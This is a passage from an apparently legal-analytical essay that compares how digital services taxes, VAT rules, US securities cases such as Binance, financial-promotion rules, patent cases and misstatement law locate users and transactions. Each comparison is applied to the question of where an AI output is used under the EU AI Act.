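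The French formula also assumes that a user in France brings in as much money as a user elsewhere. Suppose 6% of a platform's advertisements are displayed in France, but they sell for twice the average price. They earn 12% of the platform's revenue, but France applies its tax to only 6% of the revenue. The British method could capture the higher price if the company's records separate revenue by country. The French method needs less information, because a company only has to count displays, not trace the payment for each one.

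### The 2025 ruling on the French share

Digital Classifieds France, an online advertising company, challenged the tax before the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether French laws comply with the constitution. Airbnb's Irish company and two others intervened on its side. According to *The Constitutional Framing of the French Digital Service Tax* (Leal, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the challengers argued that tax law is traditionally based on where a company carries out its activities or where its revenue comes from, and that the percentage of users connecting from France was a poor substitute for either. They said the tax therefore breached the principle of equality.

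The Conseil rejected the challenge on 12 September 2025. It accepted that the tax covers transactions with a French user even if part of their value arose outside France. It held that counting users was a rational way to choose what to tax, because the services are intangible and the tax is aimed at companies with a large digital presence in the country. Burg's *Constitutional Court in France Validates Digital Services Tax* gives the same account of this point. The Conseil also held that a rate of 3% was not excessive.

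The ruling is good evidence that a legislature may use the location of users to divide up an intangible business, but it gives less support to any particular way of locating them. The Conseil was deciding whether the method was rational enough for a tax, not whether IP addresses place people correctly, and it gave the legislature wide discretion. A court might want better evidence of one person's location if a prohibition or a large penalty for a company depended on it.

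### What an error costs

Suppose a company earns €2 billion worldwide from a taxable service, and France taxes a share of that revenue equal to its share of the service's users. If 6% of the users are in France, the French tax base is €120 million, and at 3% the tax is €3.6 million.

If one French user in twenty appears to be abroad, perhaps because they use a virtual private network, the French share falls from 6% to 5.7%, the base falls to €114 million and the tax falls to €3.42 million. France loses €180,000, or 5% of what it was owed, but the tax still works. Some errors will also cancel out, since a few people in Belgium or Spain will appear to be in France, but they will not fully cancel if most run in the same direction.

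The tax can tolerate the error because it divides a total, but a rule on whether a law applies gives a yes or a no. If a lender's records wrongly place the woman in Lyon outside the EU, and her rights depend on her location, she may receive no explanation.

A yes-or-no test can still give the right answer when some users are misplaced. Under the French guidance, a service is supplied in France if it has at least one user there during the year. The company in the example passes that test even if it misplaces half its French users. The British judges reasoned similarly about Clearview's database. Location errors become serious when the count is close to the threshold, as with a single loan applicant or a small employer with two foreign candidates.

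The French tax itself has such a line, because the €25 million threshold applies after the company has calculated its French share. Suppose a company has worldwide revenue of €800 million and a French share of 3.2%, both constant from year to year. Its French revenue is €25.6 million, so it owes €768,000. If it wrongly places one French user in twenty outside France, its French revenue appears to be €24.32 million and it owes nothing. In the first example, the same error cost France only 5% of the tax. Companies complained about this feature too, and the Conseil replied that any threshold inherently leads to unequal treatment of companies just above and just below it.

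Britain softened the effect by exempting the first £25 million of UK revenue. A company with £25.6 million pays 2% of £0.6 million, or £12,000, so a small error in measuring revenue near the threshold has little effect on its tax bill. An AI law can't easily copy this design, because a duty such as a bias audit can't be scaled down to a small fraction. But a regulator can scale a fine to the number of people affected in its territory, and a legislature can impose the most burdensome duties only on companies with many local users.

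Tax authorities have also had little trouble collecting the money. The UK government reported that HMRC had found no avoidance or fraud, and that companies had promptly paid all the tax it had identified as due. The government's review gives no rate for location errors, so it does not show whether the companies placed their users in the right country. Collection has clearly gone better than it has for the fines against Clearview. The companies that pay the tax are large, do continuing business in Britain and have a lot to lose there.

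France also requires companies from most countries outside the EU to appoint a representative in France who undertakes to handle the formalities and, if necessary, pay the tax for them. This is a much stronger commitment than a representative makes under the GDPR. Companies must also keep monthly counts, a description of how they located users and the underlying data, so that inspectors can check the method. According to CMS, the authorities can do this until the end of the sixth year after the one for which the tax is due.

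### VAT: two pieces of evidence for each sale

Sellers have to locate customers more exactly for value added tax (VAT) than for a digital services tax, because they must choose a country for each sale. Since 1 January 2015, EU countries have taxed telecommunications, broadcasting and electronic services where the customer consumes them (Lachapelle, 2015, *Services numériques & TVA*). A film-streaming company therefore has to know whether a subscriber is in Hungary, where the standard rate is 27%, or Luxembourg, where it is 17%.

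EU Implementing Regulation 282/2011 contains the rules on proof. For an ordinary online sale to a consumer, the seller needs two pieces of evidence that do not contradict each other. They can include:

- the customer's billing address
- the IP address of the device, or another form of geolocation
- bank details, such as the location of the account used for payment
- the country code on the phone's SIM card
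- the location of a fixed telephone line that delivers the service
- other commercially relevant information

If the woman in Lyon subscribes while visiting Montréal, her IP address is Canadian, but her billing address and bank account are French. The seller can rely on the two that match and charge French VAT. If her bank account were in Britain, no two would match, and the seller would have to look for another piece of evidence, such as her SIM card.

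A seller whose cross-border sales of these services total no more than €100,000 a year may need only one piece of evidence, provided it comes from someone in the transaction other than the seller or customer. In some situations the regulation sets a presumed location. For instance, a hotel that sells internet access in its lobby can normally treat the guest as being at the hotel. A seller who wants to use a different location from the presumed one needs three consistent pieces of evidence.

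Requiring two pieces of evidence of a customer's location is most useful when they can go wrong for different reasons. If each is wrong for 5% of customers and the errors are independent, both will be wrong for only 0.25%, and some of those pairs will disagree, revealing the mistake. But a billing address and a bank account are seldom independent. Someone who has moved to Lisbon and kept a French account may still have the old French address attached to it, so the two records can agree because both are out of date.

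This method would suit an AI law better than the French formula because it settles individual cases. But it depends on a sale to the person whose location matters. In the loan example, VAT records would identify the customer as a bank in Paris. The woman has no subscription, SIM card or internet connection that the Lagos company can check. The company's best evidence would be the address on her loan application, if the bank sent it with the rest of her file.

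### The OECD's ranked evidence and fallback formula

The British and French governments always intended to replace their taxes with an international agreement. Under its central part, which negotiators at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) called Amount A, countries would share the right to tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals, according to where those companies' customers and users were.

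Amount A would have covered groups with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. A quarter of the profit above that 10% would have gone into the shared pool. For example, a group with revenue of €30 billion and a profit of €6 billion would have had €3 billion of profit above the threshold, so €750 million would have gone into the pool. If 6% of the group's revenue came from France, France could have taxed €45 million of the pooled profit.

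The OECD's 2020 blueprint ranked the evidence a company would use to determine where its revenue came from, with a separate ranking for each kind of business. For an advertisement targeted by the viewer's current location, a company would start with the geolocation of the viewer's device, then try the IP address, and then turn to other information. It could move down the list only if the better evidence was unavailable or unreliable. Drafts from 2022 onwards gave companies more freedom to choose among reliable indicators, but a formula remained the last resort.

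The formula, called an allocation key, depended on the type of revenue. For many consumer sales, it used each country's share of consumer spending. Suppose a company knows that it earned €10 million in a region but cannot tell which countries the buyers were in. If one country accounts for 60% of the region's consumer spending, the formula assigns €6 million to that country.

A ranking makes two companies with the same records more likely to reach the same answer, which HMRC's approach does not guarantee. But it can force a company to use the highest-ranked record when a lower one is plainly more accurate, unless the exception for unreliable evidence is broad. The ranking could be adapted to AI outputs fairly easily, but the fallback formula could not, because it would assign some of a company's outputs to every country in a region without evidence that anyone had used one there.

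The OECD published the text of a treaty on Amount A in October 2023, but countries missed their target of signing it by the end of June 2024. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the wider OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. This was a setback because the treaty could not take effect without countries that were home to most of the groups it covered. In September 2025, the think tank TaxWatch described international efforts as deadlocked, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Could Raise £5 Billion From Digital Tax, Think Tank Says* (2025). The UK government acknowledged two months later that there was still no final agreement, and the temporary national taxes that the treaty was meant to replace remain in place.

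### Chatbots and AI search

Neither tax has a category for chatbots, so a company has to work out whether its service fits definitions that legislators wrote before chatbots became common. That depends on what the service does and, in France, on how it makes money.

An AI search service that searches the web and writes an answer probably counts as a search engine in the UK. The Finance Act does not fully define the term, and HMRC's *DST16200* gives the term its ordinary meaning, an online service whose core purpose is to let users search for webpages or information across the internet. The guidance says results will "usually" appear as a list of links or other information ordered by relevance, so HMRC does not require a list of links. An AI summary at the top of a conventional results page is a clearer case, because the page already belongs to a search engine.

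A general chatbot is harder to classify. HMRC's *DST16400* limits the category to substantial services whose core purpose or business involves running a search engine, and people use chatbots to write letters and computer code as well as to look things up. A chatbot that answers only from what its model learned in training does not search the internet. One that searches for some questions might or might not qualify. If it gets its results from another company's search engine, HMRC may treat that company as the provider of the search, because *DST16600* applies this rule to websites that display results from someone else's technology. None of these three pages mentions AI, so applying them to chatbots is an inference.

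A private conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to count as social media. *Digital services tax* (2020) treats a service as social media only if one of its main purposes is to promote interaction between users and a significant feature is making users' content available to other users. An app on which people publish AI-generated videos for others to watch and discuss could meet both conditions.

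In France, an ordinary chatbot subscription does not seem to fit any of the four services in the DGFiP's guidance. The subscriber pays for material from the company, not for contact with other users, and LégiFiscal's *La taxe sur les services numériques* lists the supply of digital content among the exclusions. The Conseil constitutionnel drew a similar distinction when it approved a tax on services that get their value mainly from users' activity rather than from the provider's own content.

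The French result changes if a free chatbot shows targeted advertisements to people on devices in France, because the revenue then appears to fall within the advertising category, whatever the chatbot is for. The UK would not tax the same revenue unless the chatbot also counted as a search engine, a social media service or a marketplace. Neither tax would cover the Lagos company's credit scores, even if the company were large enough to be liable, because it sells predictions to banks and does not run a search engine, connect users or deal in advertising.

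## Binance: locating a trade on an exchange with no stated home

A digital services tax only requires a company to estimate what share of its users are in a country, but American securities law requires a location for each trade. In private lawsuits, that location usually depends on where the parties became bound to the trade. Courts developed this rule for ordinary securities, and in 2024 a federal appeals court applied it to crypto-assets sold on Binance, an exchange that denied having a headquarters anywhere.

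### From conduct and effects to transactions

For decades, federal courts applied the law against securities fraud to cross-border schemes if enough of the dishonest conduct took place in the United States or the scheme had substantial effects there. The Supreme Court ended both tests in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010), a case about a bank whose ordinary shares did not trade on any American exchange. The bank had bought HomeSide, a mortgage company in Florida, and in 2001 it wrote down HomeSide's value, which lowered the bank's share price. Australians who had bought the bank's shares before the write-downs sued in New York. They alleged that HomeSide and its officers had manipulated financial models to make the company's assets look more valuable.

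Some of the alleged deception took place in Florida, but the court held that American law did not cover it. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the justices found no sign that it had. They also thought the old tests had become complicated and unpredictable because judges were guessing case by case what Congress would have wanted. Applying the statute to trades abroad would probably conflict with other countries' laws, and the justices reasoned that Congress would have addressed those conflicts if it had meant the statute to apply there.

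Most disputes of this kind have some contact with American territory, so the court needed a way to decide which contact matters. It used the statute's "focus", which it found to be the purchase and sale of securities, not the place where a deception began. The rule against fraud therefore covers securities listed on American exchanges and "domestic transactions in other securities". A court applying this method to the AI Act would have trouble choosing one focus, because recital 22 mentions both preventing circumvention and protecting people in the EU.

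Opinio Juris' *International Securities Fraud Makes Supreme Court Debut* (2010), published the day after the ruling, objected that the new test left Americans who trade abroad unprotected, along with some foreigners whom Americans defraud from the United States. The following month, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to try to restore versions of the old tests for cases that the government brings, but private investors still have to show a domestic transaction.

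### When a private trade is domestic

Courts then had to decide what makes an off-exchange trade domestic. The usual answer comes from *Absolute Activist Value Master Fund Ltd. v. Ficeto* (2012), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Nine Cayman Islands hedge funds said that a group including their investment manager's chief investment officer and a California broker had cost them at least $195 million. The group allegedly had the funds buy shares in very small American companies, then traded the shares back and forth among the funds to push up the price. In one trade, a fund sold 100 shares at 6,000 times their valuation six months earlier.

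The court held that the trades were not domestic merely because the companies and the broker were American and the companies had registered the shares with the federal regulator. The funds had to allege facts suggesting that the parties incurred "irrevocable liability" in the United States, or that title to the shares passed there, and the court let them rewrite their complaint to do so. Parties incur irrevocable liability when they can no longer back out of the trade. According to Law360's *Binance Ruling Spotlights Muddled Post-Morrison Landscape* (2024), every federal appeals court to consider the question had adopted this test by May 2024.

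Under this test, a court has to identify when and where the parties became bound. An American victim, product or intermediary is not enough.

### An exchange that denied having a location

In the Second Circuit case *Williams v. Binance* (2024), buyers who lived in five US states and Puerto Rico sued Binance for selling unregistered securities and for operating without registering as an exchange or broker. They had bought tokens, a kind of crypto-asset, most of which had lost nearly all their value. For the purposes of the appeal, Binance did not dispute that the tokens were securities, but it argued that the trades were not domestic.

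Each part of these trades was hard to locate. The tokens existed only as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep at once. Binance started in China and moved its nominal headquarters to Japan and then to Malta. When the Maltese authorities denied responsibility for Binance, its chief executive said the exchange had "always operated in a decentralized manner".

The trial court had dismissed the case. Seward & Kissel's *Home Is Where Your Server Is* reports that the judge found that American servers, an English website and several employees in California were not enough to make Binance a domestic exchange, and that buying tokens while in the United States did not make a purchase domestic. The appeals court reversed the dismissal on 8 March 2024. At this early stage, the buyers only had to make a plausible case, and the judges found that they had done so in two ways.

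The first depended on matching, the step in which Binance's software pairs a buyer's order with a seller's. Neither trader could cancel after matching, and both parties to the lawsuit agreed that liability was irrevocable by then. Binance said that matching took place on its platform and that the platform was not in the United States. The court replied that even if an exchange has no physical location, the place of matching "cannot be 'nowhere'". It then considered the complaint's allegation that Binance ran on Amazon's cloud service, with much of the equipment and most or all of its data in California. The buyers added that American servers were more likely than Binance's other servers to have handled orders sent from the United States.

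The judges drew on *Choi v. Tower Research Capital*, a 2018 case about Korean futures that traded at night on an electronic platform in Illinois. The trades cleared in South Korea the next morning, but the court held that buyers and sellers had already committed to each other in Illinois. The comparison with Binance is imperfect because nobody in *Choi* disputed where the platform was.

The second way depended on what the buyers did at home. They accepted Binance's terms of use, placed orders and sent payments from their own states. Under the terms, Binance could refuse to cancel an order even before it was matched, so a buyer could be committed once they had placed the order. In an earlier case, *City of Pontiac v. UBS*, the court had held that placing an order from the United States for foreign shares on a foreign exchange was not enough on its own. It distinguished that case because the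 exchange there was Swiss, while Binance claimed no location, and because the Binance buyers had also made payments and given up their power to cancel.

Both ways of locating a trade can be correct at once. A trade has at least two sides, and the court accepted that people can become bound at more than one time and place. It added in a footnote that a trade might fall under several countries' laws, especially if an exchange had tried to escape all of them.

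The judges also suggested that the result might differ if a trade passed through an American server but everyone involved knew the exchange was registered abroad. But Binance had not registered in any country, and no other government seemed to claim authority over it, so applying American law carried little risk of a conflict. The server is therefore a fallback for cases where better evidence of location is missing, much as HMRC uses an IP address when there is no billing address.

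The Supreme Court declined to hear Binance's appeal on 13 January 2025, according to Freshfields' *Second Circuit*. That left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The buyers would still have to prove which servers matched their orders if they relied on that part of the case.

### Which of these facts an AI output shares

Most of the facts in *Binance* have equivalents in the loan example, but most of those equivalents locate the bank or the provider rather than the applicant.

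| Fact in *Binance* | Equivalent in the loan example | Whom or what it locates |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers accepted the terms at home | The Paris bank signs a contract with the Lagos company | The customer |
| Buyers placed orders at home | The bank asks for a score | The customer |
| Buyers paid from home | The bank pays for the score | The customer |
| Servers in California matched orders | A server computes the score | The computation |
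| An order became binding when the buyer sent it, or at matching | No close equivalent | Nobody |
| Binance named no home, and no other regulator claimed it | None, since the company is openly in Lagos | Nobody |

The gap in the fifth row matters most. A credit score is a prediction and binds nobody. If the bank approves a loan, it and the applicant sign an agreement, and a court can ask where they became bound. A refusal produces no agreement. A test based on binding acts would therefore identify a location for approved applicants but not for the woman in Lyon, who has more reason to want the law's protection.

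A court could adapt the test to look for the moment when someone gives the output a practical consequence, such as when the bank sends its refusal, which would be in Paris. But the adapted test is close to a reliance test and no longer depends on consent, which made the original useful for contracts.

The test fits much better when an AI system makes contracts itself. Suppose a man in Denver tells an AI agent to invest $5,000 in tokens, and the agent places the orders a week later from a data centre in Ireland. He accepted the terms and sent the money from Colorado, as the Binance buyers did from their states, but he did not place the orders there. If he had named the tokens and the price, a court could easily treat the later orders as carrying out a commitment he made in Denver. If he had left every choice to the agent, there would be a stronger case that he became bound in Ireland, though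 it would be odd for him to lose American protection because of where a cloud company had spare capacity. The Binance court's caution about trades that happen to pass through a server would help him.

The server row also shows why the fallback suits the loan example poorly. If the Lagos company rented computers in Frankfurt, a German server would compute the score, but the company would still have a known home and a government with authority over it. Nothing in *Binance* suggests that the server's location should then outweigh everything else.

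### Choosing where to be bound

The main objection to a test based on binding acts is that the parties can choose where those acts happen. An exchange could write in its terms that no order binds anyone until a computer in Singapore accepts it. An AI provider could write that its customers take delivery of every output in Lagos. Such clauses take almost no effort to add, and they change nothing for the people affected, who did not agree to them.

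The Second Circuit limited this power in *Parkcentral v. Porsche* (2014). In the United States, hedge funds had entered into swaps, contracts whose value tracked the price of Volkswagen shares, which traded only on foreign exchanges. According to Gibson Dunn (2014), the funds sued over allegedly fraudulent statements that Porsche had made primarily abroad. The swaps satisfied the *Absolute Activist* test, but Porsche was not a party to them. The court dismissed the claim and held that a domestic transaction is "necessary" but does not by itself make the statute apply (quoted in Katten).

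The court again considered conflicts between countries. If a domestic swap were always enough for American fraud law to apply, two parties in New York could expose a German company to it by betting on its shares, regardless of what the company had done or where. Sullivan & Cromwell (2014), the law firm that represented Porsche, stresses the court's view that applying American law on these facts would conflict with foreign law.

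An AI provider can easily end up in Porsche's position. Suppose a French insurer and a French bank agree on a payment that depends on the Lagos company's scores for a group of Nigerian borrowers, without telling the company. Their French contract would be a weak reason to apply European law to how the company built its model.

*Parkcentral* answers only half of the objection, though. It stops parties from bringing a distant company under American law through a contract the company had no part in. It does not help a buyer whose contract places the binding act abroad to avoid American law, because *Parkcentral* still requires a domestic transaction. *Binance* handles that problem better, since the court considered the buyers' conduct and the exchange's equipment instead of accepting the exchange's description of itself. But Binance had no official home, and a provider that names a real one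 would have a stronger argument.

The ruling also restores some of the uncertainty the Supreme Court wanted to remove. Reinhart's *Second Circuit Grafts Predominance Test on to Morrison* argues that the court in effect revived the old conduct test in reverse, so that foreign conduct can defeat a claim even when the trade was domestic. The federal appeals courts in San Francisco and Boston have since refused to follow *Parkcentral*. An AI law that combined a simple connecting factor with an exception for mainly foreign cases would probably produce similar disagreements.

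### Websites that American investors can read

Many registration duties in securities law apply to offers, so a company can fall under that law before anyone has agreed to buy. A website makes an offer visible everywhere. In its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Use of Internet Web Sites* (1998), the US Securities and Exchange Commission said registration would depend on whether the offer targets the United States, not just on whether people there can see it.

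A foreign company can generally show that it is not targeting Americans if it both displays a prominent disclaimer on its site that the offer is only for other countries and uses reasonable procedures to avoid selling to Americans, such as asking for an address or telephone number before a sale. The disclaimer fails if the site's content contradicts it, for example by promoting an offshore investment as a way to avoid American income tax.

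If a buyer lies about where they live, the SEC does not blame a company with adequate procedures unless the company had signs that the buyer was American. Such signs include payment drawn on an American bank, an American taxpayer number, and a statement by the buyer. A company that sees one should check before selling, and a company that discovers it has sold to Americans may need better procedures. The SEC expects more of companies here than the European Commission expects of providers in its guidelines on the AI Act.

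The buyers alleged that Binance closed its site to American users in September 2019 while advising them how to get back in through virtual private networks. If so, closing the site would not count as a precaution. The SEC warned in 1998 that sham procedures would not protect anybody.

The guidance covers registration and does not change the rules against fraud. It defines an American by residence, so someone who lives in Chicago still counts as American when reading an offer on holiday in Madrid.

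### The UK rule on financial promotions

The UK starts with a wider rule. Section 21 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* prohibits anyone from communicating "an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity" in the course of business unless they are an authorised firm or such a firm has approved the content. A message from abroad falls under the rule only if it is "capable of having an effect in the United Kingdom". The Financial Conduct Authority explains in *PERG 8.8 Having an effect in the United Kingdom* that the message need not actually have an effect, and that an inducement sent to someone in the UK clearly qualifies.

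This rule is broader than point (c) of the AI Act, which requires someone to use the output in the EU, and broader than the effects test in the Intel case, which required a probable effect. An exemption narrows it considerably. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Communications to overseas recipients* exempts a message if the person receives it outside the UK or if the sender directs it only at people outside the UK. A company that wants customers in both Canada and Britain therefore cannot use the second part of the exemption. Lexology's *Quick view* (2025) makes the same point about foreign crypto companies, which have had to comply since October 2023 even if they do not aim their promotions solely at UK customers.

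The UK rule also gives different results from the American definition because it depends on where a person receives the promotion. It does not cover someone from Manchester who receives one in Madrid, whereas the SEC still counts the traveller from Chicago as an American.

### Investment advice from a foreign chatbot

Suppose a company in Singapore sells subscriptions to a chatbot that recommends shares. Its public website is the easy part, because a disclaimer and a residence check at sign-up could plausibly satisfy the SEC's guidance on advertising, even though people in Chicago can read the site.

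The chatbot's replies are harder to classify. The SEC distinguishes web pages, which anyone may look up, from emails, which a sender directs to particular people. Email senders have to work out whether their offers are going to people in the United States. A chatbot's reply has features of both, since the user starts the exchange but the system writes the answer for that user alone. Email seems the better comparison, because the company knows which account will receive each reply.

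A chatbot company may also know much more about its customers than a website owner did in 1998. Suppose a woman in Chicago signs up with a friend's Singapore address, then asks what to do with her American retirement account. Her question is close to the SEC's example of a buyer whose statement reveals that he lives in the United States. Because the company's system used her words to write the advice, it would be strange to let the company ignore them when deciding whether it may serve her, even if no employee read them.

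The company could have to register as an investment adviser even if it did not have American customers in mind. The 1998 guidance describes an exemption for foreign advisers that have fewer than fifteen American clients and do not hold themselves out as advisers in the United States. Congress has since narrowed that exemption, and a popular chatbot would soon have exceeded even the old limit.

Under the UK rule, the result depends more on what the chatbot writes. A reply that urges a customer in Manchester to buy a particular share is probably an inducement, while a neutral explanation of how bonds work probably isn't. The inducement can have an effect in the UK whether or not she buys. If the company isn't authorised, it needs an authorised firm to approve the content, and approval works much better for a fixed advertisement than for replies the chatbot has not yet written. The company may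 find it more practical to keep UK customers out.

The location of the computers can matter here too. The FCA's *PERG 8.10 Types of financial promotion* (2005) separates real-time promotions from others, and a chatbot that starts a conversation to recommend a share might be making an unsolicited real-time promotion. The exemption for overseas recipients covers such promotions only if the sender makes them from outside the UK. If the Singapore company ran its model on servers in London and messaged a customer in Toronto, someone would have to decide whether the message came from London or Singapore. A company with a known office and staff in Singapore has a good argument for Singapore, by analogy with the limits in *Binance*.

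The company could also sell its recommendations to a human adviser in Toronto, who rewrites them for a client in Manchester. The adviser sends the promotion, so the UK rule most naturally applies to the adviser. The client still acts on a recommendation that began in Singapore, but the company may not know she exists.

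## Patents and misstatements: the place where a result is received and acted on

Courts in two other fields have had to decide where someone used a result that came from another country. In patent cases, judges have decided where a computer system that spans a border is used. In misstatement cases, where people sue because they believed false information and lost money, judges have had to decide where the claimant relied on that information. Together, these cases come close to defining what it means to use an output, though none of them was about AI.

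### The BlackBerry relay in Canada

Research in Motion (RIM), a Canadian company, sold the BlackBerry, a handheld device that received email over a wireless network. The Federal Circuit's *NTP, Inc. v. Research In Motion, Ltd.* (2004), an opinion the court later replaced, describes how a message travelled. Software on the customer's computer or mail server copied each new email, encrypted it, and sent it to a "Relay" in Canada. The Relay translated the message and passed it to a wireless network, which delivered it to the handheld without any command from the user.

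NTP, which owned patents on sending email to mobile devices, sued RIM in Virginia. Under American patent law, anyone who uses a patented invention "within the United States" without permission infringes the patent. RIM argued that nobody used the whole system in the United States, because the Relay that controlled it was in Canada. A jury found for NTP.

In August 2005 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, rejected RIM's argument as it applied to the system. It held that people use a system where they put the whole of it into service, meaning where they control it and obtain "beneficial use" of it. RIM's American customers sent and received messages on handheld devices in the United States, so they used the system there.

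The court took this test from *Decca v. United States* (1976), a case about a radio navigation system with one of its transmitting stations in Norway. A receiver worked out its position from the difference in time between the stations' signals. The judges found it hard to say that anyone had made the system in the United States, but easier to say where it was used. They reasoned that a navigator uses the Norwegian station wherever the navigator receives and uses its signals. They also relied on the US government's ownership of the equipment and its control of it from the United States. The BlackBerry customers had no such ownership or control of the Relay, so the 2005 ruling stretched the earlier one considerably.

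### Why a method is different from a system

A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what it protects. Some of NTP's claims covered a system (a set of connected parts), and others covered a method (a series of steps). The Federal Circuit reasoned that a person can use all the parts of a system together from one place, but that a method consists only of its steps, so a person uses it within the United States only if every step happens there. Each of NTP's disputed method claims included a step that only the Relay performed, so RIM's customers had not infringed them.

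Under the ruling in *NTP v. RIM*, customers had used the system in the United States but not the method, even though their actions were the same. RIM called this distinction "untenable" when it asked for a rehearing, according to Crouch (2005). RIM wanted the court to narrow the rule for systems, but its objection could equally support a wider rule for methods. Patent lawyers can often describe one product as a system or a method, so the result may depend on how they drafted the claims.

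The method rule would be a poor guide to the AI Act because point (c) would cover almost nothing if every step had to take place in the EU.

NTP also argued that the emails were products that RIM had made abroad by a patented process and then imported. The court disagreed because a product under that part of the statute has to be a physical article. The credit score from Lagos would not be an import on this reasoning either, so a law meant to cover the score has to refer to its use.

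### A casino in Antigua and DNA data in Taiwan

British courts reached a similar result for systems and went further for methods. In *Menashe Business Mercantile Ltd. & Anor v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2002), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a patent on a gaming system made up of a host computer and a player's terminal. William Hill, a British bookmaker, supplied customers with a program, usually on a CD, that turned their home computers into terminals. The host was in Antigua or Curaçao. Under the Patents Act 1977, a company can infringe by supplying an essential part of an invention in the UK if the part is meant to put the invention "into effect in the United Kingdom". William Hill argued that the invention did not take effect in the UK because its host was in the Caribbean.

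The trial judge thought it was enough for the invention to have an effect in the UK. The Court of Appeal reached the same result but rejected that reasoning, because an effect could be economic, physical or even emotional. It looked instead at who used the system and where, and decided that the punter used it at home in the UK, because the input to the host and the output from it mattered to the punter and the host's location did not matter to anyone.

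This distinction between use and effect supports the view in the Swiss commentary that a Swiss employer's ranking of EU applicants is not used in the EU.

The High Court of England and Wales' *Illumina, Inc v Premaitha Health Plc* (2017) concerned patents on methods of testing a foetus's DNA from a sample of the mother's blood. Premaitha sold a test that estimated the risk of Down's syndrome and two similar conditions. It also asked the court to declare that a different version, which it was only proposing, would not infringe:

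1. A laboratory in the UK receives the blood sample, prepares the DNA and sequences it.
2. The laboratory sends the raw data to Taiwan.
3. Computers in Taiwan analyse the data and generate a report.
4. The report returns to the UK, where staff format it and share it with the patient.

Premaitha argued that detection and analysis were central to the patents, and that both would happen in Taiwan. The judge, Henry Carr, asked where "in substance" someone would use the process, and decided it was the UK. The laboratory would handle the blood and run the sequencing machine there, the computers in Taiwan would only apply predetermined steps, and the output would come back "for use in the United Kingdom". He quoted *Menashe* for the point that a computer's location is irrelevant. He also thought any other answer would make infringement far too easy to avoid, because companies can readily send data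 abroad.

An American court that followed *NTP* would probably have decided the point the other way, because at least one step of the method would happen in Taiwan. *Illumina* is also a ruling by a single trial judge. Premaitha obtained permission to appeal (Life Sciences IP Review, *Premaitha granted right to appeal infringement judgment*, 2018) but later agreed to license the technology (IPKat, 2019).

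Mondaq's *Infringement by overseas servers revisited* counts two English cases that found infringement and one that did not. The one that did not, *RIM v Motorola* (2010), concerned a method of operating a messaging gateway. The judge asked the two questions from *Menashe* but answered them differently, finding that RIM operated the gateway and did so in Canada, although people in the UK sent and received the emails.

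The loan example partly resembles both *Illumina* and *RIM v Motorola*. The Paris bank sends a woman's details abroad and gets back a number, much as the British laboratory would send data and get back a report. But the bank does little of the work, and the Lagos company operates the model, as RIM operated its gateway. The company may therefore be the one using the model, in Lagos. But point (c) is about the output, which the bank uses in Paris, so control over the computation matters much less than control over what happens to the result.

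### Where a claimant relied on a false statement

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which many state courts follow. Under the *1st Restatement of the Conflict of Laws on Torts*, a wrong occurred in the state where the last event needed to make someone liable took place. This gave a single answer, but the last event could have little to do with the rest of the dispute. Under the Restatement (Second), published in 1971, courts were to weigh several contacts to find the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case.

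Section 148 lists six contacts for fraud and misrepresentation. Its second part applies when the claimant acted on a false statement at least partly outside the state where the defendant made it. The Oklahoma Supreme Court's *Weber v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (2010) quotes all six contacts. In the loan example, suppose the woman in Lyon was in fact a good borrower, and the bank sues the Lagos company for the profit it lost by turning her down. The table applies the contacts to this case, treating France and Nigeria as if they were two American states.

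| Contact in section 148 | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Where the claimant acted in reliance on the statement | Paris |
| Where the claimant received it | Paris |
| Where the defendant made it | Lagos |
| The parties' homes and places of business | Paris and Lagos |
| Where any tangible thing in the transaction was | None |
| Where the claimant must perform a contract that the statement induced | None, because the bank refused the loan |

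The woman's home is not in the table. She is not a party to this lawsuit, and she never received the score or acted on it.

Courts weigh these contacts rather than count them, so the place of reliance does not always determine which law applies. Riker Danzig (2012) describes a consumer fraud case against Mercedes in which four contacts, including receipt and reliance, favoured the buyers' home states. The court still applied New Jersey law to all the buyers' claims because the conduct they complained of took place in New Jersey.

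Reliance also counts for less when it is spread across several states. In *Weber*, Mobil had sent identical letters in 1968 telling about 1,600 owners of oil and gas royalties that they would not bear operating costs. Mobil said the owners lived in 40 states, but most appeared to live in Oklahoma, so Oklahoma law was the strongest candidate. In an earlier case about air bags, the same court had refused to let car buyers sue together for fraud because they had presumably received the statements at home in 51 jurisdictions. Under this approach, a credit score that goes to one bank is easy to assign to a jurisdiction, but it is harder to assign a chatbot's false claim about a product when thousands of people read it at home.

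### BP's Dutch shareholders

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform in the Gulf of Mexico killed people and caused a large oil spill. VEB, a Dutch shareholders' association, later sued BP in Amsterdam. It alleged that BP had misled investors about its safety programmes, the size of the spill and its own responsibility. VEB acted for people who had bought, held or sold BP's ordinary shares through investment accounts in the Netherlands, although the shares were listed in London and Frankfurt.

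EU rules on jurisdiction let claimants sue where "the harmful event occurred", which includes the place where the damage occurred. In *Vereniging van Effectenbezitters (VEB) v BP plc* (2021), VEB argued that the damage had occurred in the Dutch accounts, where the shares lost their value. The CJEU held that the location of an account was not enough to establish jurisdiction.

The court's main concern was foreseeability. The rules are meant to protect defendants from lawsuits in countries where they could not reasonably have expected them, and a listed company cannot tell where its shareholders live or keep their accounts. A company like BP can foresee claims only in the member states where its stock exchange listing obliged it to report to investors. In *Kolassa* and *Löber*, the court had earlier accepted that investors might be able to sue at home. It explained those cases by saying that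 an issuer that files a prospectus in another country must expect badly informed people there to invest.

Scholars disagree about how much the ruling changed. EAPIL's *CJEU in Effectenbezitters v. BP* (2021) reads it as allowing claims in the place where the issuer has its reporting duties, usually where the stock exchange is. Van Bochove and Haentjens (2021), in *Effectenbezitters*, report that experts at a seminar three weeks after the judgment interpreted it differently. Vallines, in *Effectenbezitters*, argues that the account is still the starting point and that foreseeability is a further check. On either reading, an account in the Netherlands is not enough by itself for jurisdiction.

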